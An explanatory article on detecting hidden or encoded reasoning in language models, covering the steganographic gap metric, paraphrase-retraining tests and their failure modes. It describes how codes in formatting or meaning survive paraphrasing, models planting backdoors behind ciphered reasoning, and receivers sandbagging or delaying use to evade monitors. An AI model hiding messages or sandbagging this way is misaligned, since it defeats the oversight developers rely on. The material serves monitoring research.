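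Checking the flagged messages with a second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag about 90 messages with hidden content and 100 innocent ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But two detectors trained on similar data are likely to make similar errors, for instance by flagging any text with an unusual style. A different kind of test, such as altering the suspected signal, would be more useful.

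The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how often AI systems hide messages. If they never do, every alarm is false, however many the monitor raises.

### When the monitor is the weaker reader

Developers may want an older or smaller model as the monitor because it is cheaper and they trust it more. The monitored system may then be better than the monitor at decoding hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, which each hid a message in whether the words had an odd or even number of letters. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. All three had the information that the texts hid a message in binary code, which is more than a monitor would normally have.

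Ability may not explain the whole gap, because Gemini had written 153 of the texts and may have recognised its own patterns. The result is worrying for monitoring either way, because a system that reads its own text, or a copy's, would have the same advantage.

A weak reader can improve a great deal when researchers explain how to extract the symbols. On another set of 72 texts, all written by Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered five messages before the explanation and 57 after it. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30, and reconstructed all 72 when given the correct symbols. A strong reader may therefore need to discover a convention only once, after which a weaker model or a simple program can check for it until the code changes.

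Models that are good at reading hidden messages also make mistakes. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini gave the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the entire message, Gemini read the new one correctly in 48 of 49 cases. It seems to have corrected small changes to fit the word it expected. A monitor that did the same could report a plausible message that the text did not contain.

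The best reader of a model's code may be another copy of that model, but if the model is deliberately hiding something, the copy might not report it honestly. SALVE reduces this risk by testing each of the model's descriptions against the data. A linear probe doesn't rely on the model's descriptions, and it is far simpler than the model it examines.

A weak monitor can therefore compensate with better access. A developer can inspect weights and activations, collect many outputs, rerun the model with small changes and give the monitor more time to read. An outside organisation that sees only the finished messages depends more on having a monitor that can decode them as well as the receiver can.

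## Detecting hidden messages by their effects on readers

A hidden message is useful only if someone acts on it. Simmons's prisoners write to each other because they want to escape, so a warden who finds nothing in their letters can still watch what they do after reading them. Anwar and colleagues apply this idea to detection by giving the same text to two readers, one that may know a code and one that doesn't, and measuring how much it helps each. If it helps the reader that may know the code more, the text may contain something the other couldn't use.

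The comparison doesn't require a collection of innocent texts, which nobody has for a model's reasoning. It can expose messages with exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, because it doesn't rely on oddities in the text. But the monitor has to guess what the hidden information might be for, and must be able to test the suspected reader.

### Usable information

Entropy measures how much information a text contains, whether or not a particular reader can extract it. Encrypting a letter doesn't destroy its information, since anyone with the key can recover it, but a reader without the key learns nothing. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the reader's abilities. Anwar and colleagues adapted it, and in their version

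usable information = best score with the text − best score without it.

Suppose a model answers 40% of maths questions correctly when given only the questions, and 90% when also given some written reasoning. For that model, the reasoning contains 50 percentage points of usable information. If the reasoning were in French and the model could read only English, the figure would be zero.

Xu and colleagues scored readers by the probabilities they assigned to the right answers. Anwar and colleagues allow any score and mostly use accuracy. Comparing probabilities between language models is unreliable because the comparison is sensitive to differences in style, and people who oversee AI systems usually care more about whether a model's answers are right.

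A reader can always ignore a text, so by this definition usable information is never negative. If a text lowers a model's score in an experiment, the researchers count the gain as zero.

Processing a text cannot increase a KL divergence, but it can increase usable information. Translating a French text into English adds no facts, but it makes the text useful to someone who reads only English. Similarly, a model that spends longer processing a text may extract more usable information from it.

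### The steganographic gap

The receiver is the model under suspicion. In a chain of thought, it is also the sender, since it reads its own writing. The sentinel is a trusted model of about the same ability, without access to the suspected code.

Both models attempt an audit task, a question with a known answer that the hidden information might help them find, with and without the text. In most of the experiments they must answer immediately, so that any improvement comes from the text and not from new reasoning. The audit task can differ from the task the text was written for. For example, if a model wrote its reasoning while programming, the audit task might be to explain how the program gets around a safety check.

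The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's usable information ÷ receiver's usable information).

A normalised gap of 0 means the text helps both models equally, 1 means it helps only the receiver, and a negative value means it helps the sentinel more.

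In one test, a receiver had learned to track a coin through a series of flips using four codewords, and the sentinel knew only two of them. Reading the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the sentinel's by 0.37, so the normalised gap was

1 − 0.37 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.29.

The sentinel could use about 71% of what the receiver could use, and the other 29% was available only to the receiver.

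The normalised gap can mislead when the receiver gains little. If reading a text raised the receiver's accuracy by two percentage points and the sentinel's by one, the normalised gap would be 0.5, although a one-point difference could easily be luck. Anwar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which written reasoning helps a great deal.

The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the audit task, not its amount. If the task is to name a diagnosis, a single hidden bit that reveals it produces a large gap, while a long hidden message about something else produces none. Message length does matter for statistical detectors, because a longer message generally leaves more evidence in the text.

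Anwar and colleagues also show that the older statistical definition of security is a special case of theirs. In this case, the audit task is to tell coded messages from innocent ones, in equal numbers, and the receiver always succeeds. The sentinel's best result then depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference any test can achieve between the rates at which it flags coded and innocent messages. The normalised gap is 1 minus this distance.

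If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the gap is 1. If they diverge by 0.1 bits, or about 0.069 nats, a standard inequality limits the distance to

√(0.069 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.19,

so the gap is at least 0.81. A well-hidden message therefore produces a large gap, while in the statistical approach it produces little or no evidence.

### Experiments with planted codes

Current models have only weak steganographic abilities, so Anwar and colleagues inserted their own codes and checked whether the gap changed as expected.

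The first experiment used a simple letter-substitution cipher. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, wrote reasoning for school maths problems, harder exam questions and coin-flip puzzles. It then acted as the receiver and read this reasoning in plain text, while a second copy acted as the sentinel and read a version with some of the words enciphered. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. Nobody had to decode anything, so the experiment tested the measure but not its ability to find a real code.

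When a smaller model served as the sentinel, the gap was negative at low levels of encryption. The smaller model did worse without the reasoning, so it had more to gain from it. A weak sentinel can therefore cause a monitor to miss a code, as well as raise a false alarm.

In the coin-flip experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model with no code, one with two codewords and one with four. They then paired the models as receivers and sentinels:

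| Receiver's code | What the sentinel knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No code | Same model as the receiver | 0.01 |

In two of these pairings the sentinel lacked exactly two codewords, yet the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. A sentinel that knows part of a code may be able to work out the rest from context. The number of codewords a sentinel lacks is therefore a poor guide to how much it will miss, so a monitor has to measure the sentinel's performance.

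Another experiment came closer to a realistic threat. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while solving programming problems and inserting a backdoor that a secret input would trigger. The audit task was to find the secret input from the reasoning, excluding any reasoning that stated it in plain text. The gap grew for every sentinel they used as they increased the training examples from 2,000 to 6,000.

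Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the more advanced GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read each other's ciphers, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards limited its performance. If safeguards were the cause, part of the measured gap came from the sentinel's refusals to answer rather than an inability to read the cipher.

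#### The choice of audit task

The same text can show a large gap on one task and none on another. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. They also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts, chosen at random.

The gap stayed near zero when the audit task was to answer the maths question, because the sentinel could follow the numbers. It rose sharply with the amount of encryption when the task was to say whether the text mentioned being tested. A monitor that checked only the maths would have detected almost no hidden information.

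#### Helping the sentinel read

If the gap measures what a sentinel can't decode, it should shrink when the sentinel gets better at decoding. The researchers tested this by making two sentinels think longer about reasoning that used the two coin-flip codewords. Each time a sentinel was about to stop, they added the word "Wait" so it would continue. As the sentinels thought longer, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often stated outright which codeword meant heads and which meant tails.

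The researchers also trained a small model to paraphrase the reasoning that used four codewords. Paraphrasing can close the gap either by helping the sentinel or by destroying information that the receiver needs. To encourage the paraphraser to help the sentinel, they rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it whenever the receiver's answer changed. The sentinel then gained much more from the text, the receiver lost little, and the gap nearly disappeared, so the paraphraser had in effect learned to translate the code. A paraphraser trained without the reward for a small gap did not achieve this.

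That result requires a receiver to test, correct answers to score against, and a sentinel that doesn't already know the code. With all three, a developer could get a readable version of the text without working out the code by hand.

A related approach changes how the sender writes. Anwar and colleagues describe tandem training, which West and colleagues proposed in 2025. During reinforcement learning, a weaker model with fixed weights occasionally writes tokens in place of the stronger model. The stronger model earns its reward only if the combined reasoning still works, so it has to write reasoning that the weaker model can continue. This training made the stronger model perform worse, though still better than the weaker one.

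The gap was large for the coin-flip codewords even though they form a visible cipher, not a steganographic code. A positive gap can show that a text carries something the sentinel can't use, but somebody has to look at the text to judge whether it is also disguised.

### Rewording the reasoning and retraining

Developers can reword text to limit how much information a hidden channel can carry. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Fabien Roger instead used rewording to test whether a model had been relying on such a channel.

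He took 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7's base model (the version before reinforcement learning) to imitate the original reasoning and another to imitate the paraphrases. Each copy then solved new problems by writing its own reasoning in the style it had learned.

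If the original model had used the choice between numbered and bulleted lists to record a bit it needed later, a good paraphrase would scramble that choice. The copy trained on paraphrases could not learn the code and should do worse. But the two copies scored almost the same on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, so Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in the model's performance on them.

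He got similar results with four weaker base models. They did much worse than Claude 3.7's base model overall, but they did about as well learning from paraphrases as from originals. When he had the reasoning paraphrased in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent, scores fell slightly.

Roger also tried deleting words at random. Removing 5% of the words slightly reduced the performance of one of the weaker base models, and removing 20% reduced it much more. This could mean that the deletions had disrupted a fragile code, or that the model had trouble learning from damaged text. The losses were about the same for originals and paraphrases, which favours the second explanation.

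Finally, he trained models to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both did badly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from having more tokens to compute with. This may not hold for every model and task, since rows of full stops helped newer models in Karpov's later tests.

#### How much encoded reasoning the test could miss

A paraphraser might replace one code with another. For example, if it always swapped numbered and bulleted lists, the choice of list would still carry the same bit. Roger accepted this objection but pointed out that the paraphrases were more standardised than the originals and that random sampling had varied their wording.

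He thought that rewording must have broken at least a fifth of any link between style and later reasoning. The true contribution of encoded reasoning would then be at most about five times the difference between the two copies. He put this upper limit at roughly 7 percentage points, which implies a measured difference of about

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 points.

Written reasoning as a whole improved performance by more than 50 points, so even the upper limit was a small part of that gain. A measured difference of 5 points on a future model would raise the limit to 25 points, or up to half of the gain. Roger wrote that such a result would worry him a lot.

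The estimate assumes that breaking a fifth of the code removes at least a fifth of its benefit. Roger called the estimate a rough sketch because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the improvement. He also acknowledged that rewording would not remove a code based on meaning, but he guessed that current models used such codes as little as they used codes based on style.

Another reader doubted that the model had any reason to develop a code, since there was no evidence that its training had penalised long reasoning. Roger replied that developers could control the length of the model's reasoning, though all the examples he used had a fairly generous limit. He thought the result mostly ruled out the idea that even mild pressure for brevity would produce a lot of hidden reasoning. The result is weaker evidence about models under strong pressure.

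A more direct test would paraphrase each part of the reasoning while the model is still working, so that the model never reads its own words. Roger tried this informally. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks reduced its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing. A drop after paraphrasing could therefore come from the distraction of the block format rather than the loss of a hidden message. Training the model on divided text first might reduce the distraction.

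#### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since used the retraining test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card it published in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the card reports that training on paraphrased reasoning did not hurt performance, and Anthropic took this as evidence against steganography in the model's extended thinking. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning.

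This is some of the most relevant evidence on default behaviour, because the test examines reasoning that a developer's own training produced. But it only covers codes that the model learned during reinforcement learning. In Gwern's account of how codes spread, a model learns them earlier, from text that other models wrote. The base model might then already know the code and start using it again after training on paraphrases, so the test would find no difference.

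#### Why both results are ambiguous

Similar scores can mean that there was no code, but Anwar and colleagues list other explanations. The code may have survived the paraphrasing, in which case both copies could learn it. Or neither copy may have learned the code from the examples, even though the original model used it.

A difference in scores is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed a useful code, dropped ordinary reasoning steps, or produced text that is harder to learn from.

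Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step on its own. They adapted the loan-application task, in which nationality determines the right decision and finances alone predict it about 70% of the time. They trained versions of another open model, Qwen3-30B, to reveal nationality in their summaries through six simple codes: two based on formatting, two on wording or grammar, and two on the meaning of the text. The trained readers were right every time on the original summaries.

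The researchers then paraphrased the summaries in two ways. The light version used instructions adapted from Roger's, while the heavy version told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden channel. The table gives the readers' accuracy afterwards:

| What carried the code | After light paraphrasing | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
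| Type of list | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light paraphrasing fully removed only one code. It left the heading code untouched, so Roger's assumption that paraphrasing breaks at least a fifth of a code doesn't hold for every kind. Neither version of the paraphrasing had much effect on the codes based on meaning.

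Even some apparent successes of heavy paraphrasing are doubtful. A reader that chooses correctly between two equally likely options 38% of the time would be right 62% of the time if it reversed its answers, so the synonyms still carried some information.

Heavy paraphrasing also damaged the content. A language model that compared samples judged that 16% of the heavy paraphrases had lost or changed relevant information, compared with 3% of the light ones. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. When the researchers paraphrased summaries that contained no hidden code, a reader's accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. A developer who saw a similar fall after retraining might wrongly conclude that a hidden code had been broken.

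These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't show that it failed in Anthropic's tests. The researchers planted clear, consistent codes, while a code that develops during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for slanted descriptions than mathematical reasoning does, although the order in which a model tries methods in its mathematical reasoning could also carry information.

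#### The gap on the same six codes

Anwar and colleagues trained a sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries and compared it with receivers that knew the codes. On ordinary summaries, the sentinel was right 68.2% of the time, close to the limit for a reader who doesn't know the applicant's nationality. On coded summaries, every receiver beat it, by 27 to 52 percentage points.

Two of the gaps were larger than expected because the sentinel did no better than chance. With the heading code, the sentinel struggled mainly because the style was unfamiliar. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. Rewriting did not help with the invented risk categories. Those summaries contained false warnings that misled the sentinel, while the receiver had learned what the warnings really meant.

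The gap also showed which codes had survived paraphrasing. For the code based on reading facts favourably or unfavourably, the gap was 28 points before paraphrasing and 30 after heavy paraphrasing. A developer could therefore use the gap to check a paraphraser before relying on the retraining test.

This comparison favours the gap in one respect. Anwar and colleagues knew that the codes carried nationality, so they could choose an audit task on which nationality mattered. An investigator who doesn't know what a code carries might choose a task on which that information doesn't matter. The retraining test has the same difficulty, because it examines only the task the model was trained on.

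### Looking for the ability through transfer

The steganographic gap and the retraining test both look for hidden content in text that a model has already written. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, published on 4 December 2026, Shiromani and three co-authors study whether a model could reason steganographically at all. Developers who rely on reading a model's chain of thought could judge its safety better if they knew whether it had this ability.

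Transfer learning is the effect that training on one task has on a model's performance on another. A person who knows Spanish usually learns Italian faster than someone who doesn't, so a fast start in Italian is some evidence of earlier Spanish lessons. Similarly, unusual progress on one task can be evidence of a skill the model learned on another, even if the model never displays that skill openly.

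Such a clue needs careful controls, because two tasks that involve hidden reasoning also share ordinary skills, such as following a format or solving the underlying puzzle, and any of these could transfer. This kind of evidence also concerns only what a model can do, not what it does by default.

### What detection by effects requires

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the steganographic gap:

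- The monitor can intercept a message and replay it to both the receiver and the sentinel.
- The monitor can observe how they respond without letting them do anything dangerous or irreversible.
- The hidden information affects their responses before the test ends.

A developer that inspects its own model's reasoning can usually meet these conditions. It can show the same text to any number of models, run their actions in a sandbox and see the answers immediately. An organisation that monitors messages to another company's agent may be able to copy the messages but not test the agent.

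#### Choosing the audit task

The audit task must be one that the hidden information helps with, and someone must know the right answers. Anwar and colleagues recommend using many tasks, each based on a specific threat, much as security testers try a list of known attacks.

They also prove that no finite list of audit tasks is complete. For any list, a sender could hide a random bit unrelated to every task on it. Someone who knew the code could read the bit perfectly without improving their score on any of the tasks. However, adding a task never makes evasion easier, and a sender can evade the whole list only with information that is useless for every task on it. This is a significant restriction if the list covers the harms that matter most.

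This method doesn't detect hidden information that is irrelevant to the task, which is sometimes convenient. A watermark is hidden information, but it doesn't help anyone solve a maths problem, so it produces no gap in readers' performance on that task, whereas a statistical detector might flag it.

A more serious problem arises when the test leaves out information that the receiver will have later. Suppose a secret is either 0 or 1, and the receiver will later see a random bit that is absent from the test. The hidden message encodes only whether the secret and the random bit are the same. During the test, the message reveals nothing about the secret, so the gap is zero. If the receiver then sees that the random bit is 1, it can infer from the message "same" that the secret is 1.

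The missing information could be a web page, a file, or a sign that the model is no longer being evaluated. Tests are therefore more reliable when they closely match the conditions in which the model will work. Those conditions are hard to reproduce for agents that use tools or browse the web.

#### Choosing the sentinel

If the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, a gap can appear even when the message hides nothing. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a message containing a 0 or 1 with random noise added. A receiver that picks the nearer value is right about 69% of the time. A sentinel that can't do this and always answers 1 is right half the time, so the gap is 19 percentage points.

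This is why they recommend trying several sentinels of different ability. The sentinel could also be a person, or a model that approximates human understanding. The gap would then measure how much of a text's useful information human readers can't use, which is close to what oversight is meant to prevent.

A sentinel closely related to the receiver is the most natural match in ability, but it may also be able to decode the hidden messages. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that models with a common origin can share signals that mean nothing to other models, and the GPT-4.1 sentinels decoded a related model's cipher better than the GPT-5 sentinels did. If both the sentinel and the receiver can decode the messages, the gap between them is small and the code goes undetected. A sentinel from another family is less likely to decode them but may differ from the receiver in many other ways.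 Using both kinds of sentinel gives an investigator a better chance of telling whether a gap comes from a hidden code or from other differences between the models.

The definition also uses the best scores the receiver and sentinel could achieve, but researchers usually estimate these by prompting, which can fall short. This probably happened in the coin-flip experiment, where reading the reasoning improved one receiver's accuracy by 0.52. Without the reasoning, that receiver can have been right at most about 48% of the time, slightly below the accuracy expected from always guessing heads. Underestimating how much the sentinel can get from a text creates false alarms, and underestimating how much the receiver can get from it causes real codes to be missed. Further training or taking the best of several attempts can reduce these errors.

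### Readers that underperform or wait

A receiver could hide its code by deliberately doing badly on the audit task, which is known as sandbagging. If it scores no higher than the sentinel, the gap between their scores disappears. Anwar and colleagues accept that this could happen and note that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.

They argue, however, that sandbagging is harder here than in an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored the text would look suspicious, because even a reader without the code usually learns something from the text. To escape notice, the receiver would have to match the sentinel's score, and the monitor can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once.

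This reply works best when a receiver can't easily separate the hidden content from the visible content. A receiver that can separate them could use the simpler strategy of reading the visible text honestly and ignoring only the code. It should then score about as well as any sentinel of similar ability, without needing to know which one the monitor is using. Consistency checks might still catch it if it used the code in some attempts and not in others. A probe of its internal activity might also show that it had decoded the message, whatever answer it gave.

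Sandbagging is less of a concern for codes that arise by accident, so the gap should reveal them more reliably than codes from a model that deliberately evades oversight.

Delayed use is harder to deal with. A receiver might store what it has learned, behave normally during the test and act on it a week later. Anwar and colleagues consider this the main security weakness of their method. They think it is manageable when a model reasons about a single question, because the model normally uses its reasoning immediately to produce an answer. An agent that keeps notes or remembers earlier tasks has more opportunity to wait.

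The monitor can shorten the delay by asking about the information instead of waiting for the receiver to act on it. In the programming experiment, the researchers asked for the secret input without waiting for anyone to trigger the backdoor. But a receiver that is waiting for a later opportunity could refuse to reveal the information or pretend not to know it.
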